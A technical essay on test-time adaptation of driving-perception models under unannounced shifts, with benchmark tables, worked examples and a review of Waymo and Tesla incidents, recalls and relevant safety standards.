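An adaptation routine that gets no signal when a shift begins also adapts on ordinary roads. In *AR-TTA*, Sójka, Twardowski and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by classifying images in batches of ten from two long streams of driving images. CLAD-C contains 17,092 real images in chronological order, and SHIFT-C contains 380,667 simulated images from 14 combinations of weather and time of day. The table gives accuracy on both streams and, for comparison, on the corrupted photographs of CIFAR-10-C.

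| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CLAD-C, day | CLAD-C, night | CLAD-C, all | SHIFT-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 56.5% | 86.6% | 71.2% | 81.3% | 93.5% |
| New batch-normalisation statistics | 75.0% | 72.2% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 85.1% |
| TENT | 76.7% | 72.4% | 69.8% | 71.5% | 82.7% |
| EATA | 78.2% | 72.2% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 85.1% |
| SAR | 75.2% | 72.2% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 85.1% |
| CoTTA | 75.7% | 72.4% | 72.9% | 72.6% | 77.4% |
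| RMT | 83.1% | 74.5% | 78.4% | 75.3% | 95.9% |
| AR-TTA | 78.8% | 87.8% | 75.7% | 83.7% | 94.8% |

Every method improved accuracy on the corrupted photographs, but only AR-TTA did so on the real driving stream. The others lost the most accuracy in daylight, when adaptation was unnecessary. CoTTA gained 1.7 points at night but lost 14.2 in daylight. On SHIFT-C, its accuracy was 9.7 points below the unadapted model's in the first condition and 24.5 points below in the last.

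Most of the damage on CLAD-C comes from the normalisation statistics. At ten frames a second, a batch of ten covers one second, so its frames are almost identical while a car waits behind a van at a red light. The edge-contrast feature used earlier to explain batch normalisation had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in training. If the van's rear doors fill the view with strong edges, the mean might rise to 14 and the standard deviation fall to 2. An edge with a value of 14 then produces an output of 0.5 instead of 2.5, the same as ordinary background, even though neither the weather nor the lighting has changed.

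*NOTE* (2022) drew attention to correlated streams, in which consecutive frames tend to show the same classes. Entropy minimisation goes wrong on these streams, because a model that labels everything "car" scores well on a batch full of cars. NOTE instead updates the model from a memory of earlier images, balanced across the predicted classes, rather than from the latest frames alone.

Like the remedy described earlier, AR-TTA mixes the training statistics with those of the current batch, but it adjusts the weight $\beta$ of the new statistics. The weight is a running average of $1 - e^{-\gamma D}$, where $D$ measures how far the current statistics are from the previous ones and $\gamma$ is a constant. With $\beta = 0.1$, the edge in the queue would produce an output of 2.4, close to the original 2.5. On CLAD-C, this mixing raised the accuracy of a plain teacher-student method from 71.1%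 to 83.8%, and this gain accounts for all of AR-TTA's advantage. However, a queue also changes the statistics, so $D$ can be large without a shift.

AR-TTA also stores 2,000 labelled training images and blends them into its updates. On CLAD-C, the stored images did not improve overall accuracy, but they raised the average accuracy per class from 59.6% to 63.1%, so they seem to help with rare classes. RMT, which replays the whole labelled training set, did best on SHIFT-C but did worse than the unadapted model on CLAD-C.

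### How fast to learn

In SHIFT's shortest continuous sequences, the new conditions are fully present after 20 seconds, while the longer sequences change more slowly. Sun and colleagues updated a segmentation network with TENT on every frame and found that a high learning rate worked best for fast changes and a low one for slow changes.

Suppose each update, one per frame, closes 1% of the remaining gap between the current weights and the ideal ones for night. After 200 frames, or 20 seconds, the network has closed 87% of the gap. At a tenth of that rate, it has closed only 18%. But if night takes 100 times as long to fall, the network takes 20,000 large steps at the higher rate, many of them based on wrong predictions. A car entering fog can't predict how quickly the fog will thicken, so it can't set the right rate in advance.

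The car also cannot tune the learning rate as it drives, because it has no labels to measure accuracy with. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (2022) ran entropy minimisation at three learning rates on a stream of similar images. The model was collapsing at two of the three rates, but this could be seen only by using the labels, because the entropy curves gave no practical way to tell whether adaptation was helping.

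Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested ten methods in *On Pitfalls of Test-time Adaptation* and concluded that choosing their settings is very difficult, because each update depends on the batches before it. Results also varied greatly with the pre-trained model. Even when they used test labels to pick the settings, no method could handle all the common kinds of shift. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) chose settings without labels and found that the ranking of methods changed. Some methods that had done well with label-based tuning did badly.

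Newer work supports the finding that no method suits every shift. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) compared over 20 methods. It recommends updating normalisation layers when images are corrupted, and using methods that account for the order of the stream when class frequencies change. An engineer therefore needs to know the kind of shift to choose a method, but isn't told this when the shift is unannounced.

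### Collapse on long streams

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) define a model as collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model. They suspected that existing tests were too short to reveal collapse, so they built a stream of 7.5 million images, ten times the usual length and equivalent to almost nine days of video at ten frames a second. One synthetic corruption fades out as another fades in, while the difficulty for an unadapted network stays constant at one of three levels. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50 network.

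| Method | Shorter test | Long stream, easy | Long stream, medium | Long stream, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New batch-normalisation statistics | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| TENT | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA (EATA without its weight penalty) | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
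| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA looked better than EATA on the shorter test, but its predictions were almost always wrong on the medium stream. Both methods filter out the same unreliable images, so EATA's penalty for moving away from the original weights, rather than the filter, prevented collapse. With a vision transformer, even EATA did worse than the unadapted model on the medium stream, scoring 38.5% compared with 42.0%.

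RDumb is ETA with a reset to the original weights every 1,000 updates. It beat every earlier method in the table and scored 50.2% with the vision transformer. Resetting loses little accuracy because ETA reaches its best accuracy within about 200 updates and then declines more slowly than it rose. In tuning tests, accuracy stayed between 46.0% and 46.7% for reset intervals of 500 to 2,000 updates, but fell to 42.1% for an interval of 125.

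Re-estimating the normalisation statistics worked well on the long stream but badly on Sójka and colleagues' driving streams. The long stream draws its images at random from ImageNet, so consecutive images are not correlated the way frames are when a car waits at a red light. It therefore tests whether errors build up over time, but not whether correlated frames distort the statistics.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* reports that several newer teacher-student methods collapse as TENT and CoTTA do, both on computed corruptions and on drawings and other renditions of objects. It also criticises RDumb because accuracy drops sharply after each reset and someone has to choose the interval between resets. A car that reset its model on a timer could lose its adaptation to fog while still driving through it.

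Press and colleagues found that entropy minimisation makes a model's weights grow. The weights became extremely large only after accuracy had collapsed, so waiting for extremely large weights would not have given engineers an early warning.

### Returning to earlier conditions

The SHIFT sequences also include a return to the original conditions. TENT improved the network at night, in fog and in rain, but its accuracy in the original conditions dropped and did not recover when they returned. In the shortest sequences, the learning rate that worked best for the new condition lowered performance in the original one the most. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model adapted this way "cannot be safely deployed on the original source domain".

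Results on other simulated drives are more favourable. Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2022), in *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time*, created CarlaTTA, a benchmark of five gradually changing sequences. The "mixed cycles" sequence is five times as long as the others and repeats changes of light and weather. In the last sequence, the car also leaves the city for a motorway. The table gives mIoU for a segmentation network that scores 78.4% in clear daylight.

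| Method | Day and night | Fog | Rain | Mixed cycles | Motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 58.4% | 52.8% | 71.8% | 46.6% | 28.7% |
| 10% new statistics, 90% old | 62.7% | 56.5% | 72.8% | 52.1% | 37.2% |
| 100% new statistics | 62.0% | 56.8% | 71.4% | 52.6% | 32.8% |
| TENT | 61.5% | 56.0% | 70.9% | 50.3% | 32.0% |
| CoTTA | 61.4% | 56.8% | 70.7% | 46.4% | 33.8% |
| GTTA with style transfer | 66.7% | 61.6% | 74.7% | 60.3% | 44.8% |

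Most methods helped where the unadapted network had lost a lot of performance. In rain, where it had lost less than seven points, TENT and CoTTA made it slightly worse. This fits the results on CLAD-C, where adaptation did the most harm in daylight. CoTTA also lost its whole advantage during the mixed cycles, which Marsden and colleagues attribute to a teacher network that always lags behind the current conditions.

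GTTA redraws labelled training images in styles taken from current and earlier frames, then trains on them with their correct labels. It recovered 43% of the loss over the mixed cycles and 32% on the motorway. The method needs labelled images on board and a second network to redraw them.

Testing a method repeatedly on the same conditions shows whether it stays stable and whether it keeps learning. TENT was unstable over the ten rounds of ACDC. The method in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) had an error on CIFAR-10-C of 24.3% on the first visit, 22.4% on the fourth and 23.0% on the twentieth. It avoided collapse but gained almost nothing after the first few visits. ReservoirTTA (2025), which Maharana and colleagues discuss, aims to recognise a returning condition and reuse what the model previously learned from it.

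### Two worlds with the same images

Some shifts are beyond any method that learns only from unlabelled inputs. Such a method computes its new parameters from the original ones and the frames so far:

$$\theta_t = A(\theta_0, x_1, \dots, x_t).$$

Imagine two worlds in which the frames are the same but some of the correct answers differ. The correct answers do not appear in the formula, so the method makes the same update and gives the same predictions in both worlds. On every frame where the correct answers differ, its prediction is wrong in at least one of them. If such frames make up a share $q$ of the total, the error rates in the two worlds satisfy

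$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 \ge q, \qquad \max(\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2) \ge \frac{q}{2}.$$

Suppose that on a winter morning 20% of frames show a dark, shiny road, which could be either wet, making 50 km/h the right speed, or covered in black ice, making 20 km/h the right speed. Because the frames look the same in both cases, whatever the method learns, it will choose the wrong speed in at least 10% of all frames in one of the two cases. More frames or a better optimiser would not help.

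This is a concept shift. Maharana and colleagues give a similar example, in which the same road-surface features mean "safe" when the road is dry and "unsafe" when it is wet.

The argument limits adaptation more than it limits safe driving. It counts all errors equally, but driving too fast on ice can kill, while driving too slowly on a wet road adds a few minutes to the trip. A planner can choose 20 km/h in both cases without identifying whether the road is wet or icy. A wheel-slip sensor would provide different inputs in the two cases, but only once the car was already on the ice.

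### Assumptions that restore the possibility

Adaptation can work if something rules out one of the two worlds in advance. Label shift is one such case, because objects keep their appearance. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian for 90% of pedestrians and 10% of other objects. Outside a stadium it reports pedestrians for 26% of objects. The true share $\pi$ then satisfies

$$0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi) = 0.26,$$

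so 20% of the objects are pedestrians, and the car can adjust its expectations without a single label. On a rainy night, however, the 90% and 10% no longer hold, and the calculation gives a wrong answer with no sign of an error.

Appearance shifts don't change the correct labels, but if the training data contain no dense fog, they don't determine what the model should predict for a foggy frame. Each adaptation method therefore relies on a further assumption. Re-estimating feature statistics assumes that the shift only moves and rescales the features, which is roughly true of light fog but not of a queue at a red light. Entropy minimisation assumes that classes stay in separate clusters and that most predictions fall on the right side of the boundary, which is not the case when the model confidently labels a lorry as road.

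Gradual change is a more promising assumption. Marsden and colleagues cite theory and experiments by Kumar and others showing that a model can learn from its own predictions if each step of the shift is small enough. Suppose a detector calls a patch an obstacle if its contrast is above 7. In clear air, obstacles have a contrast of 10 and empty road has a contrast of 4. If the car drives straight into fog that halves both values, the detector labels every obstacle as road and has no correctly labelled obstacles to learn from.

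If the contrast instead falls by a fifth at a time, it first drops to 8 for obstacles and 3.2 for road. The detector still labels both correctly and can move its limit to the midpoint, 5.6. At the next step, obstacle contrast is 6.4, still above the limit, and the detector moves the limit to 4.5. After the third step, obstacle contrast is 5.1, about half its original value, and the detector still finds the obstacles.

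Experiments partly confirm that a shift is easier to adapt to when it comes in small steps, but only for a method that remains stable. When Marsden and colleagues raised the severity of ImageNet-C corruptions in steps, CoTTA's error at the highest severity was 43.1%, compared with 62.7% when that severity came at once. On CIFAR-100-C, raising the severity in steps increased TENT's error at the highest severity from 60.9% to 75.9%, because the longer stream gave it more time to deteriorate.

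The assumption of gradual change often holds in driving, since dusk and most fog change little from one frame to the next. It fails for tunnel exits, mud on a lens and sensor failures. It also fails for new kinds of object, such as a sofa, because no series of small changes connects them to the known classes.

Labels are the most reliable way to tell the two worlds apart. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) uses a limited number of labels and selects which batches to use them in. In a car, the labels could come from a remote operator, as in AdaRIP, or from later observation of where other vehicles went, as in T4P.

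### Detecting boundaries and limiting updates

Some methods try to detect the shift themselves. *Hybrid-TTA* does this by measuring the similarity between successive inputs, then chooses between updating the whole network and updating only a small part. It improved on the best earlier ACDC result by 0.6 points. ACDC suits this kind of detector because its stream jumps from fog to night between one image and the next. Dusk falls gradually, without such a jump, and the detector might mistake a turn from a street into a car park for a shift. Even a perfect detector would not identify which of the model's predictions were now wrong.

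Rejecting unreliable updates has also worked poorly on driving streams. EATA and SAR both filter out uncertain images, but on CLAD-C and SHIFT-C they scored almost exactly the same as recomputing the normalisation statistics alone. The filters restrict which images can change the learned parameters, but the statistics still change with every batch. P²-TTA uses a different test, but as explained earlier, that test loses most of its value once the planner is driving.

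Updating only a few parameters does not protect a model either. TENT updates less than 1% of the network's parameters, yet its accuracy still fell to 3.9% on the easy long stream. In AR-TTA, which protects its normalisation statistics separately, updating only the scales and shifts raised accuracy on CLAD-C only from 81.3% to 81.8%, while updating the whole network raised it to 83.7%.

How far a model can move from its original state seems to matter more than how many parameters it changes. EATA penalises that distance, RDumb periodically resets the model to its original state, and AR-TTA keeps the original statistics and replays old examples. The drawback is that the model forgets the new conditions or never fully learns them.

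### Frames needed and time available

ETA needed about 12,500 images to reach its best accuracy on a new corruption. The table converts this and other figures into time, assuming one camera at ten frames a second, and distance, assuming a speed of 50 km/h. The first row is the earlier example of a lorry stopped in fog 40 metres ahead.

| Event | Images | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaches the lorry | 29 | 2.9 s | 40 m |
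| Sójka and colleagues' batch is full | 10 | 1 s | 14 m |
| ETA reaches its best accuracy | 12,500 | 21 min | 17 km |
| RDumb resets (after 1,000 batches of 64) | 64,000 | 1 h 47 min | 89 km |

The figure for ETA may be too pessimistic for driving. Much of the improvement comes before the peak. A segmentation network also gets far more information from each frame than a classifier does, because it makes a prediction for every pixel, and six cameras would collect 12,500 images in three and a half minutes. But successive frames from a car are nearly identical, whereas ETA's images were independent, so a car might need more images.

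*In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) found that TENT's results on CIFAR-10-C varied greatly for batches of 1 to 16 images and much less for batches of 16 to 128. A batch of 16 takes 1.6 seconds to fill, so the car is 18 metres from the lorry before the first update can start. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs roughly that distance to brake to a halt on a dry road.

Computing time adds to the delay. On a desktop graphics processor, Sójka and colleagues needed 8 seconds to classify 10,000 very small images without adaptation, 16 seconds with TENT and 319 seconds with CoTTA. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023) accounted for such differences by letting the data stream continue while a method was still computing. Most methods then did worse, because slow ones missed some of it.

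Adaptation suits shifts that last, such as a new city, a change of season or a lens that gets dirtier over a week. In the first seconds after entering a fog bank, the car has to rely on its original model and on a planner that reduces speed when less of the road is visible.

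## How vehicles in service handle conditions they were not prepared for

A commercial robotaxi relies on more than its driving model when conditions change. Its operator limits where and when it drives, gives it ways to get help or stop, and sends new software to the whole fleet after something goes wrong. Much of the public record of these measures concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because it has filed several recall reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator.

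### From operating limits to new software

The first protection is to keep cars away from conditions they may not handle. Regulators approve an outer limit, called the operational design domain. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger domain on 21 November 2025, with new areas including San Diego and Sacramento. Within that limit, Waymo can close a road on its maps or stop service during a storm. These restrictions work only if the operator learns of the condition before a car meets it.

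The car's software checks for trouble during the drive. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a defect notice that Waymo submitted, the company's cars now slow down when they detect that they may be in a freeway construction zone, even if they aren't certain.

If a car's software remains uncertain, it can request remote assistance. In Waymo's system, a person in an operations centre answers the query or suggests a path, but the software still controls the car. This resembles AdaRIP's expert queries, except that traffic keeps moving while the person responds.

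If the car cannot continue, it should stop somewhere safe. The kerb on a quiet street is usually safe, but a live freeway lane is not. The car has to choose where to stop using the same sensors and software that ran into difficulty.

Finally, engineers study the incident, change the software, test the new version and send it to the fleet. For a fault involving school buses, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a fix that Waymo validated and then rolled out in steps.

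Waymo's recall reports on flooding and construction zones describe changes to maps, operating limits and software releases, which engineers make centrally. The reports do not mention cars updating their own model weights on the road, though that does not prove it never happens. Central releases make it easier for a regulated company to establish how its cars behave. Waymo identified the vehicles in both recalls partly from the software on each one. If every car had adapted its weights to the streets it had recently driven, a version number would no longer identify how a car behaves, and a test of one car would be weaker evidence about the others.

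### Standing water

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo gave this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covers 3,791 vehicles, which Waymo said "may slow but not stop" for such water on higher-speed roads. The incident happened in San Antonio, and The Next Web reported that the water swept the car into a creek.

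The car recognised the hazard well enough to slow down, so the clearest failure was in its response. Waymo left the cause field in the recall report blank. The Next Web blames the lack of a hard-stop rule for water, but that explanation is not in the report. The car might also have underestimated the water's depth, in which case the failure was partly one of recognition.

Waymo tightened its operating limits on the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars from driving at times and in places where faster roads were more likely to flood. This interim remedy made cars less likely to meet a flood but did not change what they did when they met one. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. NHTSA noted in a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the final remedy was still under development,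 and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

A storm in Atlanta soon showed the weakness of relying on forecasts. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that streets flooded before any flash flood advisory went out, though it said such alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. A passenger said her taxi first got stuck in a flooded church car park, where it had tried to pull over for safety. The newspaper also asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, but Waymo did not answer.

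With the weather limits in place, some shifts that would have been unannounced now came with warning, but the Atlanta storm did not. Waymo then halted service in five cities. In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith called a pause responsible in the short term, but argued that a robotaxi service must eventually work in bad weather because the rest of the world has to.

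Waymo resumed passenger rides in San Antonio in September. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reported that the company had made its alerts react faster to heavy rain and improved the cars' ability to detect floodwater and adjust their navigation. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) reported that Waymo opened the service to all riders in the city in October. Neither article gives test results. Better detection would help the car slow down or change route earlier, but in April the car detected the water and still drove into it.

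### Closed freeway lanes

The construction-zone recall, decided on 8 June 2026, involved 3,871 vehicles. It resulted from six events in Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo reported that the cars had not recognised the signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures.

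On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction zone. In its report to NHTSA, Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. It did not say which reason applied to each of the seven events.

The two explanations require different fixes. Suppose a lorry brakes hard in front of the car, and the car steers through a gap between cones into an empty lane. If the car did not recognise the cones as a closure, it needs better perception. If it recognised them but treated the lorry as the greater danger, engineers instead have to change how the planner weighs the two hazards.

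Waymo's remedy addressed both. It also made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, improved their response to emergency vehicles in those zones, and made more remote assistance available if a car entered one. Waymo installed the software between 16 and 29 June. Freeway operations started to resume on 25 June, although SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) dates the return of passenger service, beginning in Phoenix, to the end of July.

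The problem came back in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, citing a new recall filing, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV said the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May. It cited three cars that entered a construction closure near Burlingame and another that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic.

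Waymo then suspended freeway driving in all its American markets, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It filed a new recall on 19 November, which covered 4,488 vehicles according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo was still working on the remedy. The company attributed the events to "unusual circumstances", which leaves unclear whether the cars missed the closures or recognised them and drove on.

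The June software did not completely fix the problem. It may still have reduced the rate of such incidents, since the fleet had grown and Waymo had expanded its service area in August. To judge that, we would need to know how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after the update, which Waymo did not include in the June recall report.

### A power cut across San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. According to the company, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. CBS News lists the episode among Waymo's software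 struggles, though the company's account suggests that remote assistance was as much a part of the problem as driving.

By that account, the cars recognised the unusual condition and responded cautiously, but the service could not answer their requests fast enough. Suppose 20 staff each take 30 seconds to handle a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal evening, ten requests a minute cause little delay. If an outage raises the rate to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach the front.

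A city-wide shift affects many cars at once, so it is not covered by a staffing plan based on ordinary days, when cars mostly get into difficulty at different times. Each stopped car also blocks the road for others, so a stop that is safe for one car may not be safe or sensible for a whole fleet. Waymo again updated the whole fleet, giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the need for confirmation but makes the cars' own decisions matter more.

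### How quickly the fleet receives a remedy

In two other cases, an operator's repairs took a long time or failed to end the problem. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The earliest affected software listed in NHTSA's recall report was released on 20 August 2025, which suggests that an update introduced the fault or made it worse. School buses are common in American traffic, so this was not clearly a case of unfamiliar conditions.

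The other fault concerned police hand signals. On 8 May 2026, a car stopped as an officer had directed. Cross traffic then hid the officer, and AutoSpies reports that the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The car had recognised the signal but did not keep obeying it after the officer disappeared from view.

The table shows the time from the first incident in the available accounts to the software change. The hand-signal dates come from AutoSpies and The Straits Times, and the flooding date is when CultureMap San Antonio reported the update.

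| Fault | First incident | New software | Time taken | Later incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | first corrected release on 5 November 2025 | 44 days | most violations under review came after the update |
| Construction zones | 11 April 2026 | all driverless vehicles by 29 June 2026 | 79 days | 11 closed-lane incidents from October |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | in place by 18 September 2026 | up to 5 months | cars stuck in Atlanta before the software update |
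| Police hand signals | 8 May 2026 | completed on 6 November 2026 | 182 days | none reported |

Most of the test-time methods in the previous section update in seconds or minutes, far faster than any of these repairs. But Waymo's engineers can find out what the car should have done and test a new version on old situations before releasing it. Because a release goes to thousands of cars, it can correct one car's mistake in all of them, but it can also spread a fault just as widely.

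Testing has not guaranteed that updates work. The Straits Times reported in November that NHTSA had opened an inquiry, covering nearly 3,000 vehicles, into whether the school-bus update worked. The slow form of adaptation appears to have been incomplete for both school buses and closed lanes.

### The safety record

Waymo's cars appear to crash less often than human drivers overall, though much of the evidence comes from the company. In CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, Waymo cites 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury. The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, so the total number of accidents is a misleading measure of the trend.

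The failures also caused less harm than they could have. The flooded car in San Antonio was empty, and Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents behind the November recall. But the hand-signal fault led to a collision, and federal agencies are investigating a separate case in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

Closed construction lanes, like fallen ladders, are too rare to affect an average crash rate much. The average is the better guide to whether robotaxis reduce injuries across a city, but judging the risk to road workers requires the crash rate in construction zones.

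### Tesla's software in reduced visibility

NHTSA is also examining Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, which steers, brakes and navigates while a human driver supervises. The inquiry began in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility and initially covered about 2.4 million cars, according to a Xinhua report reprinted by Sina as *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). A separate, later inquiry concerns traffic violations such as running red lights.

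In late March 2026, NHTSA moved the visibility inquiry to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it decides whether to seek a recall. The analysis covers 3.2 million cars. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, a Vietnamese news report, gives the total as nine incidents, with one death and one injury. The inquiry was still at this stage in September.

Neither article explains whether the software failed to detect that its cameras' view was too limited, or detected it and kept driving. The difference matters because the human driver is meant to be the safeguard, and can slow down if warned ten seconds before a hazard but not if warned at the last moment. Soha also describes videos of drivers who appear to be asleep with the software engaged, for whom even an early warning might not be enough.

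### What the rules ask of a car at the edge of its domain

SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International, provides many of the terms used to describe these duties. It divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's supervised system, the human driver watches the road and decides whether the conditions are suitable. At Level 3, the system drives but can prompt a person to take over, for example when it is about to leave its design domain. A Level 4 system, such as a driverless robotaxi, has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. J3016 defines these roles but does not specify how reliably a car must detect fog or water.

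ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when no part has broken but the intended function is not good enough for the situation. The San Antonio flood is a plausible example, since the car detected the water and had working brakes. Under the standard, developers identify conditions that could trigger such hazards, test them and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The standard distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones, and developers try to shrink both groups. A flooded road becomes a known scenario once engineers identify it, but developers cannot tell from a list of known scenarios how many unknown ones remain. The standard sets no universal detection rate, so two companies could follow it and choose different alarms.

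California's 2026 rules require companies to answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Officials can also direct a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Sierra Daily News reports that the rules also set new standards for remote operations staff.

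An emergency zone in effect announces that conditions have changed, so it can protect cars whose own monitors have detected nothing, but only if an official knows about the danger. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 1.7 kilometres in two minutes, so the first car to reach a sudden flood has to protect itself.

### Preparing for a new city

Operators try to find differences between cities before carrying passengers. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes Waymo's expansion as a sequence of closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads. In San Antonio, Waymo's cars drove without customers for several weeks before the service reopened. Companies with testing permits together drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders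 in California* (2026).

Road testing is good at finding common differences, such as a local style of lane marking, but it is much less likely to find a flood that affects one street for an hour every few years. Engineers can recreate standing water on a closed course, but only if they have thought to test it.

Generated video can also produce rare conditions. *Drive&Gen* (2025), a paper by researchers at Waymo and elsewhere, connects a video generator to an end-to-end driving model. The researchers use the driving model to judge whether generated scenes are realistic enough for testing, because a video that convinces a person may not be useful to the model. They also vary the conditions in the videos to test which ones affect the model, and train it on generated examples. They report that this training improves the model's performance outside its existing design domain and costs less than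 collecting more real drives.

Comparing how a planner drives in real and generated video is an imperfect test of realism, however. A planner that does not use ripples as a sign of deep water may drive the same way in a real flood and in a generated one with the ripples missing. The generated video would pass the test, but training on it could not teach the planner to use the ripples. Engineers therefore need to check generated floods against recordings of real ones, even though they generate floods because such recordings are scarce.
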